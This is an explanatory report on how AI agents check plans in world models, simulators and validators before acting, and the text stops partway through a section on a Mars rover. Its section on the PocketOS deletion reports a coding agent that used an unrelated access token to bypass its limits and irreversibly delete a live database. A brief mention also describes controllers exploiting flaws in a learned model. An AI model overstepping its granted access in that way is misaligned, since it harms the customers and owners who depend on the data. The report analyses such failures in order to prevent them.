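# Checking an AI agent's plan in a world model or simulator before acting

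## What it means to check a plan before acting

An AI agent is a system that repeatedly observes an environment, such as a warehouse floor, a board game or a web browser, and chooses actions in it to reach a goal. Before acting, some agents run a proposed sequence of actions through a model of that environment and look at the predicted result. If the prediction is bad, they try another sequence. The model can be a simulator that people built, a neural network trained on recorded experience, or a program that the agent wrote itself. Shipbuilders do something similar when they tow a model hull through a tank, where a failure does little harm, before building a ship whose failure at sea may be impossible to undo.

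### A robot, a charger and a pit

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. A small made-up example is enough to introduce the terms.

A robot stands on a three-by-three grid of squares. It starts on the left square of the middle row, and its charger is on the right square of the same row. The square directly below the centre is a pit. The centre square is wet, and if the robot drives right from it, there is a 10% chance that it slides down into the pit instead.

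The *state* is everything about the environment at one moment that affects what happens next. Here it is just the robot's square. The *actions* are up, down, left and right. A *plan* is a sequence of actions chosen before the robot carries it out, such as "right, right". A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each state, such as "go up from the start, right along the top row, and down at the end of it". The difference matters when something unexpected happens. If someone nudges the robot onto another square while it is following a plan, it will keep making the moves chosen for its original route, whereas a policy that covers every state will give it an action for the new square.

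The *reward* is a number that arrives after each action: +10 for reaching the charger, −100 for falling into the pit, and 0 for anything else. Either event ends the run. The *discount factor*, written γ and set between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of a whole run, its *return*, is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward after the first action, r₂ the reward after the second, and so on. Take γ = 0.9.

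A *world model* takes a state s and an action a and gives the probability M(s′ | s, a) of landing in each possible next state s′. A correct model of the wet square has M(charger | centre, right) = 0.9 and M(pit | centre, right) = 0.1. Many models also predict the reward. The environment has a true distribution, P(s′ | s, a), and the difference between M and P is *model error*. In *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto call a model that lists every possible outcome with its probability a distribution model, and one that produces a single randomly drawn outcome at a time a sample model.

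With the correct model, the robot can calculate the expected returns of two plans and compare them before it moves. "Right, right" reaches the charger or the pit on the second step, so its expected return is 0.9 × (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100) = −0.9. The better plan is the detour "up, right, right, down", which is certain to reach the charger on the fourth step and returns 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29.

If the model omits the wet patch but the real floor still has it, the predicted return of "right, right" rises to 9, the check approves the plan, and the robot drives across the water. Other model errors don't change the choice of route. The two routes have equal expected returns when the chance of sliding is about 1.7%, so the robot still takes the top row if the model's figure is 5%, half the true one. To choose correctly between these two plans, the model only needs a chance of sliding that is on the correct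 side of 1.7%.

### The loop, step by step

1. **Observe.** The agent takes in an observation and estimates the state from it. In the grid the robot knows its square, but this is unusual. Most agents get camera pixels, sensor readings or the text of a web page, and have to infer the rest, including whether a shiny floor is wet.
2. **Propose.** A search procedure, the *planner*, puts forward one or more plans. In some agents a large language model does the proposing. The number of steps a plan reaches ahead is its *horizon*.
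3. **Roll out.** The agent feeds the current state and the plan's first action into the world model, takes the predicted next state, feeds that back in with the second action, and continues to the end of the plan. One such simulated run is a *rollout*. With a sample model the agent repeats it, because a single rollout of "right, right" will usually end at the charger.
4. **Accept or reject.** Some rule turns the predictions into a decision. It may pick the plan with the highest predicted return. It may also set a limit, for example to refuse any plan with more than a 1% predicted chance of ending in the pit. If no plan passes, the agent can propose more, stop, or hand the decision to a person.
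5. **Act.** The agent carries out the accepted plan, or only the first part of it.
6. **Observe again.** The agent looks at where it has actually ended up. Making a new plan from that state is *replanning*. A gap between the predicted state and the observed one is also the agent's first direct evidence that the model is wrong.

The method's appeal is that the agent can repeat steps 2 to 4 thousands of times before step 5 without changing the environment. This also makes the method depend heavily on the model, because the agent has no other way to detect a bad plan during those steps.

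### What a check is not

*Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026), a survey from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Zhejiang University and the National University of Singapore, illustrates checking a plan with a web agent making an online purchase. Before clicking the purchase button, the agent has a model predict the resulting page. If the predicted page shows an error or an unintended charge, the agent revises its plan without touching the live site. The check affects one decision and doesn't change the agent's parameters.

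An agent is *planning without a check* when it writes "find the item, add it to the basket, pay" and then starts clicking. The plan may be sensible and carefully reasoned, but no step predicted what the last click would do. The distinction can be hard to see when a large language model chooses the agent's actions, because the same model can also serve as a world model. It does so when it receives the current page and a proposed click, and describes the page that would follow. Checking the plan then means applying a rule that uses this description to decide what to do next.

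*Training a policy inside a model* uses the same predictions for a different purpose. Developers let the agent practise on thousands of imagined purchases, score them, and adjust the policy until the scores improve. When the trained agent later reaches a real shop, it may click without running the model. Consulting a model to choose the current action is usually called *decision-time planning*, and using one to improve a policy in advance is called *background planning*. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes the two by whether the agent uses the model while it interacts with the real environment or away from it.

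The distinction matters for safety. When an agent is trained with a world model, any error in the model passes into the policy's parameters, where it is hard to find. If the agent instead consults the model at decision time, a rule or a person can inspect the prediction about this particular purchase before the agent pays. An agent can also do both, like the survey's web agent, which first uses the pages it imagines to guide individual decisions and then trains on them.

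An agent that *reviews an action after taking it* might click a button, read the confirmation page and notice that it has paid twice. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* describes the real environment as the most faithful source of feedback, but this feedback covers only actions that the agent has already executed. The harm from a mistake depends on whether the agent can reverse it. A shop may refund a double payment, but the agent can't take back an email it sent to the wrong person.

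### Learning with a model and without one

In reinforcement learning, methods that use a world model are called *model-based*. The survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes two main steps. The first is learning a model of the environment's dynamics. The second is integrating planning with learning, which includes deciding how to split a limited budget between planning and collecting real data. If people supply the model, as with the rules of chess, the agent can skip the first step. Both background and decision-time planning count as model-based, so a model-based agent may or may not check anything before it acts.

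*Model-free* methods skip the prediction of next states and learn directly which actions pay. A common version keeps a running estimate Q of the return from each action in each state, and after every real step moves it a fraction β of the way towards what the step suggests:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + β [r + γ · (best Q in the next state) − Q(s, a)]

Suppose the robot starts with all estimates at zero and β = 0.1. The first time it slides into the pit, its estimate for driving right from the wet square drops by 10. It had to fall in to learn this, and with a 10% chance of sliding, the first fall comes on average at the tenth crossing. A model-based robot can avoid that fall only if it learned about the wet square from another source, such as a person, another robot's records or a physics engine. If it has to fit its model to its own experience, it may also need to slide a few times.

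Some agents don't fit clearly into either family. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for planning inside agents that were never given a separate world model. The usual definition of planning requires an agent to interact with an explicit model, so the paper uses a looser one. Any planning inside such an agent is of little use as a check, because without an explicit model there is no predicted state for a rule to test or a person to read.

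### The several meanings of "world model"

The term "world model" has other uses, which causes a good deal of confusion. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay from a company that builds such systems, sorts them by what they output. Renderers output pixels for people to look at. One example in the essay is Google's Genie 3, which generates an explorable scene in real time. The essay acknowledges that the buildings in a generated drone shot may look flawless from above but become incoherent when someone tries to drive through the streets below. Simulators output state, meaning geometry and physics that a program can compute with. Planners output actions.

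*Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* extends the idea to "world proxies" that include memory stores, skill libraries and reward models, on the grounds that they all give an agent feedback it could otherwise get only by acting.

From here on, this report uses "world model" in its older, narrower sense, to mean anything that takes a state and an action and predicts the next state. A video generator that works from a text prompt alone doesn't qualify, because there is no action to vary. An interactive generator that responds to a user's controls can qualify, but it is useful for checking plans only to the extent that its frames are accurate about the things the plan depends on. Visual quality is a separate matter, and some of the models in later sections produce no images. They instead predict a *latent state*, a compressed numerical description that a person could not read.

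### A short history

The psychologist Kenneth Craik gave the idea its classic statement in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943). He proposed that an organism carrying a "small-scale model" of external reality and of its own possible actions could "try out various alternatives, conclude which is the best of them" and react to situations before they arose. His examples of models included the scale model of the liner *Queen Mary* that designers tested in a tank, and Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers that looked nothing like a tide but combined oscillations in the way tides do. Craik thought a model had to work like the original in the respects that mattered but could differ in all others. He also wrote that any working model is an analogy and, because it differs from the original, is bound to break down somewhere.

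Industry was running such checks by the 1970s, under the name of predictive control. According to *Origins of Dynamic Matrix Control* (Skogestad and Adams, 2025), the engineer Charles Cutler outlined one version in a 1969 thesis proposal. He tested it in 1973, when a strike left him locked in Shell's New Orleans refinery for three or four months and he needed nobody's permission. Richalet, Rault and colleagues, a French group, described a similar method in *Model Predictive Heuristic Control* (1978). Their computer tried out future control settings on a fast internal model of the plant before applying any, and they reported more than a year of continuous use on a dozen large industrial processes. Skogestad and Adams call the resulting family of methods the most widely used approach to controlling processes with many variables.

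Machine learning researchers first used world models to train agents rather than to check their plans. *First Results With Dyna* (Sutton, 1990) introduced the Dyna architecture, which learns a world model as it goes and uses it to generate extra practice. When Dyna acts, "no planning intervenes between perception and action". It is therefore a precursor of training inside a model, and is only indirectly related to checking a plan before acting.

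*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) made the term "world model" popular. Ha and Schmidhuber trained one neural network to compress video-game frames into short lists of numbers, and a second to predict a probability distribution over the next list from the current one and the player's action. For a game of dodging fireballs, they trained a small controller entirely inside the predicted game. In the real game, it survived for about 1,100 time steps on average, above the 750 at which the game counts as solved. Some earlier controllers had instead learned to exploit flaws in the model. In the car-racing experiment, the controller received the prediction network's internal state as an input and drove well, but it never simulated possible futures before steering.

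Other agents with learned models from the period did look ahead before each move. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* names two from 2019 as notable examples of decision-time planning: MuZero, which plays board and video games, and PlaNet, which learns to control simulated bodies from images.

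## Deciding which actions need a check first

Running every proposed action through a world model would slow an agent down for little benefit, because most actions do no harm or do harm that the agent can repair. Checking is useful for actions whose harm the agent can't repair, because trial and error reveals that harm only after the agent has acted.

### Why trial and error fails where errors are permanent

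An agent that learns by trial and error finds out that an action is bad by taking it. In some environments, a bad action ends the learning, as when a robot breaks, or loses more reward than the agent could ever regain. The agent therefore has to learn about these errors some other way, before it makes them.

Small risks add up when an agent takes them repeatedly. If each trial carries a 1% chance of ruin, the chance of surviving 100 trials is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and the chance of surviving 500 is below 1%. For a 95% chance of surviving 1,000 trials, the risk per trial can be no higher than about 1 in 20,000. An agent can't establish by trial and error that a risk is this low, because that would take tens of thousands of trials, any of which could cause ruin.

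The argument doesn't apply everywhere. A video game restarts after a loss, so no error in it is permanent. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that nearly all of learning theory assumes something similar, such as that no action has irreversible effects or that someone resets the agent after each episode. An agent can also learn about severe errors from mild ones. A robot that skids slightly on a damp floor learns something about wet floors, if the danger grows gradually with the amount of water. If a company runs a thousand robots, the other 999 can learn from the one that breaks. The argument still applies to a single agent facing a permanent error with no milder version to learn from.

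Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate this case with their "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent has two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever, the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't observe anything that tells them apart. No learning algorithm can guarantee a good result here. Researchers have avoided the problem by assuming that all errors are recoverable, giving the agent prior knowledge, or letting it ask for help.

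A world model is only one way of supplying prior knowledge. People can also write fixed rules, record demonstrations or stay available to answer questions. Rules are easy to apply but hard to write in full. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should avoid hitting itself, except when clapping. Demonstrations show what a careful person does, but not always how close that person came to an accident. The main advantage of a world model is that it can cover combinations of actions that nobody demonstrated or wrote a rule about.

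### Asking for help and holding back

Plaut, Zhu and Russell studied an agent that can ask a human mentor for help. The payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in every round. The agent never sees these probabilities and can only ask what the mentor would do in the current situation. Its regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own.

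The first result is negative. If the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question shrinks toward zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1, meaning the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe and the agent is almost certain to cause one. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own correct action, so an answer about one section doesn't help in another. An agent that asks too rarely has to guess in most sections. Each wrong guess is only slightly dangerous, but the risk adds up over many of them.

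Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm for cases where the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn in ordinary settings without catastrophes. Its regret and its rate of questions both go to zero as the number of rounds grows. The algorithm follows a standard learner most of the time, but asks the mentor when the current situation is too different from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the proposed action. This relies on the assumption of *local generalisation*, that an action the mentor chose in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one.

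The 2025 paper extends this guarantee to environments where actions affect later states, some changes are permanent, and the agent has to earn reward as well as stay safe. However, the guarantee is about the long run and can take many steps to apply. In the paper's bound for avoiding catastrophe, the number of questions the agent asks over T steps grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, an agent running for a million steps would ask on about 3% of them if n = 1 and about 53% if n = 10.

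A mentor may not be available at all. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, consider an agent that can either commit to its existing policy, with a reward of at most 1 but no limit on the loss, or abstain and receive zero. They prove that committing on the first round regardless of the input can make the expected loss infinite. They also prove that if every input is far from the familiar ones, no algorithm can keep its average regret low, because there is no safe place to experiment and abstaining teaches the agent nothing. Their algorithm learns near familiar inputs and abstains elsewhere. A good world model would help because it gives the agent information about an action it has not taken.

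### What a check is worth

Suppose an agent has a plan that fails with probability p. A good plan gains G and a failed one loses L. A check costs c, misses a fraction m of the plans that would fail, and wrongly rejects a fraction f of those that would succeed. Rejected plans are worth zero. Acting without a check is worth (1 − p)G − pL on average, while checking first is worth (1 − p)(1 − f)G − pmL − c. The check is therefore worth the difference:

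p(1 − m)L − (1 − p)fG − c

A check is worth running when the losses it prevents outweigh the value of the good plans it wrongly rejects and the resources it uses. Suppose a plan fails with probability p = 0.05, and the check misses a fraction m = 0.2 of bad plans and rejects a fraction f = 0.1 of good ones. Rejecting a good plan forfeits a gain of G = 10, and running the check uses c = 1 in the same units. If a failure causes a loss of L, the check's net value is 0.04L − 1.95, which breaks even near L = 49.

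| Loss from failure, L | Act without checking | Check, then act if it passes | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.0 | 7.5 | −1.6 |
| 100 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | −40.5 | −2.5 | 38.1 |
| 10,000 | −490.5 | −92.5 | 398.1 |

In the last column, where L = 10,000, checking first beats acting blindly by about 398, but the agent still loses 92 on average, so it would do better to drop the plan and get zero. With these numbers, the agent should act without checking when L is below 49 and check first when L is between 49 and 755. Above 755, this check misses too many failures, and the agent should drop the plan, ask a person, or find a check that misses fewer. At L = 10,000, the missed-failure rate would have to fall from 20% to about 1.5% before checking first beat doing nothing.

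The loss L should include any future gains that the failure prevents. If a robot that earns 10 per task breaks with 1,000 tasks left, the loss is 10,000 plus the cost of a new robot. The rule also averages losses, which makes little sense for harms that nobody would accept whatever the benefit. A fixed limit on the probability of failure works better for those harms.

The hardest number to estimate is often p, especially for an action the agent has never taken. A rough estimate is enough when the loss is large. With L = 10,000 and the other numbers unchanged, checking first is better than acting without a check whenever p is above about 1 in 4,000. The rates m and f have to come from tests of the check itself, and they remain uncertain if there are only a few tests.

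### Estimating whether an action can be reversed

L depends largely on whether the action can be reversed. Eysenbach and colleagues estimate this by jointly training a forward policy to do the task and a *reset policy* to restore the environment to its starting state. Before taking an action, the agent checks the reset policy's estimated return for it, Q_reset(s, a). If the reset policy earns 1 for a successful reset and 0 otherwise, this value is the estimated probability that the reset will succeed. When this value falls below a threshold, the agent drops the action and the reset policy takes over.

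In a small gridworld, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut hard resets, which require outside intervention, by 78% without increasing the steps needed to solve the task. In a simulated pushing task, the method needed half as many hard resets as ordinary training to reach the same reward. The method is a kind of check, but it produces a score instead of a predicted state. The score is least reliable in states the agent hasn't visited. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore train several estimators, and in the most cautious setting a single low estimate is enough to stop the action.

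Another approach estimates whether an action is reversible from the order of events in recorded runs. If whole glasses always come before broken ones, breaking a glass is probably irreversible. Grinsztajn and colleagues used this idea to define a "precedence" score in 2021. *Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025) describes the score as near 1 when one state almost always follows the other and near 0.5 when the two occur in either order. The score needs no human labels, but it depends on how the agent behaved in the recorded runs. If the agent never closed a door after opening it, opening doors will look irreversible.

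Sorstkins and colleagues keep a running average, for each state and action, of how often the agent returned to that state within K steps. They combine this with a rollback that puts the agent back in its previous state after a bad move, and report over 99.8% fewer falls in a standard cliff-walking task. In their ablations, most of the benefit came from the rollback. This limits what the result implies for real environments, where a bad move usually can't be undone as it can in a simulator.

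People can also supply the labels. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) note that every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible, so a recorded run changes from reversible to irreversible at most once. A person can find that point by binary search, which takes about 14 labels for a run of 10,000 steps. On object-handling tasks, their agent needed around 100 interventions in 3 million training steps, up to 15 times fewer than earlier methods.

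All of these estimators learn from runs that contain irreversible events. They reduce the number of permanent errors, but the agent must still make some for the estimator to learn from, unless the runs come from a simulator or another agent. Software agents can instead use what people already know about the effects of many commands. *POLAR* (2026) derives its reversibility score from hand-specified, typed relations between actions and their effects, and the agent can inspect the score before acting.

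*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) applies a simpler scheme to 536 tools that language-model agents can call through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to other software. Its five classes run from R0, for calls that only read, to R4, for effects such as disclosing information to outsiders. It puts 62% of the tools in R0 and 21% in R4. These draft labels are far from settled. When one author reviewed 148 tools with AI help, only 75 ratings matched the draft, and nearly all the others were stricter.

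A tool's class can also depend on its arguments. For example, a database query that starts with SELECT, the usual command for reading, may still call a function that changes something. Gating on reversibility alone also interrupts people a lot. On recordings of 1,209 harmless runs, a gate based on the classes would have required approval 1,904 times. Many of those actions were probably unlikely to fail, so under the decision rule the agent would often go ahead with them.

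### A deleted database and the value of an undo

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent was working in a staging environment, a test copy of the software kept apart from customers, when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete, in nine seconds, the storage volume that held the live data at Railway, the cloud host.

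When asked afterwards for an explanation, the agent wrote, "I guessed instead of verifying." This is weak evidence about what happened inside the language model, because language models can generate a plausible confession whatever the cause. The record of actions is more informative. It shows that the explicit safety rules the founder had put in the project's configuration didn't stop the command. The staging copy didn't stop it either, because a token with access to the whole account let the agent act outside the copy.

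Looking up the command and then the volume's contents would have predicted much of the damage, and would have taken far less time than the repair. The command's documentation already described the deletion as permanent, as an employee noted in Railway's *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about another customer's deletion eleven days earlier. A simulated copy of the host would have caught the error only if it included the link between that volume and the live database.

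The deleted data was recovered. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab's account for Railway, the database's host, explains that the company keeps separate disaster backups. Railway's dashboard already gave people 48 hours to reverse a deletion, but the programming interface the agent used deleted data immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to that interface. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident record with an AI-generated summary, puts the outage at 30 hours. During the outage, some rental firms couldn't find the bookings of customers who had come to collect their cars.

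Whether the deletion could be undone therefore depends on who tries to undo it. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for an exact undo: a full record of the earlier state, the authority to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the changed state. In the PocketOS case, Railway held the record, but the agent and its owner could not restore it themselves, and the deletion had already affected customers.

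Being able to undo an action can still be worth more than checking it first. Suppose making a backup lowers the plan's value by b, the backup works with probability u, and restoring from it still leaves a loss of R. The backup is then worth pu(L − R) − b. If p = 0.05 and G = 10 as before, and L = 1,000, b = 0.1, u = 0.98 and R = 20, the backup is worth about 48, against 38 for the check. It also lowers the average loss from a failure to about 40, which is below the check's break-even point, so the check isn't worth adding. The plan has an expected value of 7.4 with the backup alone, whereas doing nothing was better than running the plan with only the check. But if the backup works only 90% of the time, the average loss from a failure rises to 118 and both are worth using.

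This makes u worth testing. A backup has a low u if the command that destroys the data can also delete the backup. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* reports that after an agent deleted the database of the course platform DataTalks.Club, the owner added backups in more places, daily restore tests and deletion protection, but did not change the agent. A staging copy also helps with actions whose effects stay inside it, since the agent can try them there first, as long as it holds no key to the live system.

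Restoring a file from a saved copy can do damage. In tests by Waghmare and Sufi, it erased edits that someone else had made since the copy was saved. Merging the two versions kept those edits when they were in separate paragraphs and left overlapping changes for someone to resolve. Backups can't undo disclosures, physical harm or payments that nobody will return, so the agent has to check for them before acting. Tools for undoing effects outside the agent are also scarce. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, found any kind of rollback in only 27 of 435 works on agents, and many of those reverse only the agent's own memory or workflow.

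### Having a model without consulting it

A capable agent may already contain much of the knowledge that a check requires. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a version of this. They consider agents that receive a goal made up of a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another. Suppose that, for every goal of up to n sub-goals, an agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. Then someone who can observe its choices can work out the environment's transition probabilities. For a transition with true probability P, the error is at most

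√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The proof offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. A competent agent starts on the one it is more likely to achieve, so its first action gives information about the probabilities. A series of these choices narrows the estimate. In experiments on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the method recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals. The theorem does not extend to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, because Richens and colleagues show that such an agent can be optimal while its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities.

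The theorem shows that the agent's policy contains the information, but Richens and colleagues state explicitly that it doesn't show the agent using a model to plan. Someone could reconstruct the train timetable from the habits of a commuter who always leaves home at the right minute, whatever the destination, but the commuter may not look at a timetable before leaving. Similarly, an agent can choose well across many goals without ever computing the state that its next action will produce, and then there is no predicted state to check.

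The guarantee also doesn't cover permanent errors, which matter most here, because it assumes that every state can be reached from every other. The original proof further requires the agent to observe the full state, a restriction that the follow-up *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses.

A model recovered from an agent's choices can also miss rare events. If someone lifts the grid robot out of the pit whenever it falls in, the reachability condition holds. With n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the error for the 10% chance of sliding is then at most 6.3 percentage points, which is accurate enough to choose the right route. For a 1% chance, the error can reach 2.1 points, so the recovered model could put the risk at zero even if the robot meets the theorem's standard of competence.

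## Checking plans in a simulator supplied by people

People often understand an environment, such as a board game, a vehicle or a payment system, well enough to build a simulator of it. The simulator can include rare events that the agent has never encountered, but it leaves out anything its builders didn't think to include.

### Exact rules

In chess and Go, the rules serve as a model with no error, because they determine exactly which position follows each move. A chess program can therefore reject every illegal move and every legal move that it can show to be losing. For example, White's queen may be able to take a rook but also be the only piece preventing checkmate on White's back row. When the program simulates the capture and Black's best reply, it finds checkmate and rejects the move.

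The rules of chess don't determine what the opponent will play. Engines usually assume the opponent will make the strongest reply, so a move that passes is safe against every reply the engine has examined. But an engine can't examine every line of play. With about 35 legal moves in a typical position, there are roughly 1.8 billion sequences of six moves, counting both sides. The engine has to stop at some point and estimate how good the resulting positions are. A move that leads into a trap can therefore pass a six-move check if the trap closes on the eighth move, even though the engine's model of the rules is perfect.

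The engine also needs the full starting state, including facts that the positions of the pieces don't show. In chess, one such fact is whether the king has already moved, because a king that has moved can't castle. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, searches using supplied rules, while its successor MuZero learns its own model.

### A delivery plan, step by step

Outside games, people can write similar rules for tasks that consist of clear facts and actions. The standard language for this is the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A *domain file* lists the actions. Each action has *preconditions*, which must be true before the agent takes it, and *effects*, which are the facts it changes. A *task file* gives the objects, the starting facts and the goal. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) illustrates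 PDDL with a truck that carries a package from Paris to London. Adding one more stop to a delivery like this is enough to show how a plan can fail.

A truck is at the depot and a parcel is at the warehouse. Roads run in both directions between the depot and the warehouse, and between the depot and the shop. No road runs directly from the warehouse to the shop. The goal is to have the parcel at the shop, and there are three kinds of action:

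- **Drive** from A to B. The truck must be at A, and a road must connect A and B. Afterwards the truck is at B and no longer at A.
- **Load** the parcel at A. The truck and the parcel must both be at A. Afterwards the parcel is in the truck and no longer at A.
- **Unload** the parcel at A. The truck must be at A with the parcel in it. Afterwards the parcel is at A and no longer in the truck.

An agent proposes a plan with four steps:

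| Step | Preconditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Drive from depot to warehouse | Truck at depot: true. Road: true. | Truck at warehouse |
| 2. Load parcel at warehouse | Truck at warehouse: true. Parcel at warehouse: true. | Parcel in truck |
| 3. Drive from depot to shop | **Truck at depot: false.** Road: true. | Plan rejected |
| 4. Unload parcel at shop | Not examined | None |

A *plan validator* is a program that carries out this procedure. It begins with the starting facts and goes through the steps in order, applying each step's effects if all its preconditions hold. Step 3 fails because step 1 moved the truck away from the depot. A person could easily miss the mistake, since each step looks sensible alone and the truck did start at the depot.

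The most widely used validator is VAL. According to *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026), it checks that a plan respects the domain's constraints and achieves the goal. The goal check catches plans that break no constraints but still fail. If the truck drives to the warehouse, loads the parcel, returns to the depot and drives to the shop, every precondition holds, but the parcel is still in the truck at the end.

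A validator can't reject a plan for a reason that nobody encoded. If the road to the shop closed this morning but the task file still lists it, a plan that uses the road will pass. A plan to load a parcel that is too heavy for the truck will also pass, unless someone has given "load" a precondition about weight.

### Letting a language model propose and a validator reject

Language models used to make many such errors. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) reported in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* that only about 12% of GPT-4's plans ran without errors and reached the goal. They proposed LLM-Modulo, in which the language model supplies ideas and external "critics" decide whether a plan is acceptable.

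The language model reads the task and writes a plan. *Hard critics* then test whether the plan is correct. They can be validators such as VAL, unit tests for software, or simulators. *Soft critics* judge matters such as style or a user's preferences, and may be language models. A controller collects the objections and adds them to the next prompt. The loop ends when every hard critic accepts the plan or the allowed rounds run out.

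In the delivery example, the validator would report that the truck is not at the depot at step 3. The language model might then change step 3 to "drive from warehouse to shop", which fails because no road connects them. After the second error, it might send the truck back through the depot, which makes a five-step plan that passes.

With up to 15 rounds of feedback from VAL, the language model solved 82% of problems in Blocks World, a standard test of rearranging stacks of blocks, and 70% in a logistics test. GPT-4 alone solved about 34% of Blocks World problems when its prompt included one example. If each round had been an independent attempt with a 34% chance of success, the model would have solved over 99% within 15 rounds, so it probably kept failing on some problems even after receiving the errors. On a version of Blocks World with misleading names for the actions and facts, the model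 solved only about 10% of problems with VAL's feedback.

The arrangement guarantees that any plan it returns is valid according to the critics' model, but it may return no plan if the language model never proposes a good one. The guarantee no longer holds if the language model does the checking. When Kambhampati's group had GPT-4 criticise its own answers to a graph-colouring puzzle, it did worse than with no criticism because it passed over correct answers it didn't recognise.

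Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable and Robust LLM Planning*, tested a similar loop with at most five rounds. Their validator checked the plan's syntax, ran VAL, and compared the goal that the actions seemed to pursue with the intended one. They used language models that are now well behind the best:

| Language model | Blocks World, alone | Blocks World, with feedback | Disguised, alone | Disguised, with feedback |
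|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.5% | 69.5% | 0% | 3.8% |
| Claude 3.5 | 54.8% | 83.5% | 0% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.1% | 100% | 43.3% | 65.5% |

Feedback helped most when the language model could already produce plans that were nearly right, but the gains may be smaller than the table suggests. In a separate experiment on the parts of the method, GPT-4o alone solved 53.3% of Blocks World problems. Feedback accounted for 14.5 percentage points of the improvement, less than half of the 34 points in the main comparison.

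The claim in the title of Kambhampati's paper is now out of date. Corrêa and colleagues gave language models 360 new tasks, some with hundreds of blocks, and allowed no tools or feedback. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, while the best conventional planning program solved 234. When random strings replaced all the meaningful names, Gemini still solved 231.

Better proposals leave fewer errors for a validator to catch, but the validator is still needed. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to produce a valid plan for 115 of the 360 tasks, and VAL separated the valid plans from the rest. An agent needs to know whether its plan is valid before it acts.

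If people have already written the full PDDL model, a conventional planner can search it and return only valid plans, usually with far less computation. Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that LLM-Modulo is most useful for problems that no single formal language covers, such as planning a space mission, where separate critics can each report whether they found a fault. Their travel-planning test had critics for hard constraints, such as the budget, and for common sense, such as a variety of attractions. Ten rounds of feedback raised the success rate to about six times that of earlier methods. The best earlier result with GPT-3.5 Turbo was only 0.7%, so most plans still failed.

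*On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* instead uses VAL as a source of rewards for training a language model. This may improve the plans the model writes later, but it doesn't check those plans before an agent acts.

### Physics engines and digital twins

A physics engine calculates forces, velocities and positions over many short time steps. A robot can use one to reject a reach that would hit the table, a load that would tip it over, or a movement that needs more torque than its motors can produce.

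Whether a plan passes the check depends on numbers that people measure or guess. A wheeled robot that locks its wheels at speed v on a level floor slides a distance of v²/(2μg), where μ is the coefficient of friction and g is 9.81 m/s². At 2 metres per second, it slides 0.34 metres if μ is 0.6, a plausible value for a dry floor, and 1.02 metres if μ is 0.2, a plausible value for a wet one. A plan to brake half a metre from a wall passes the check with the dry value, but on a wet floor the robot hits the wall. The plan is safe only if μ is above about 0.41. If nobody knows the state of the floor, the agent can simulate the plan with several values of μ and reject it unless it works with all of them.

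A *digital twin* is a virtual replica of a particular machine or system. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) used one in December 2025, when its Perseverance rover made the first AI-planned drives on another planet. The rover's operators can't steer it live, because a signal takes about twenty minutes to reach Mars. They normally place waypoints on images of the terrain, send the whole route, and see the result afterwards. A mistake can strand the rover permanently. An earlier rover, Spirit, drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never moved again, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*.

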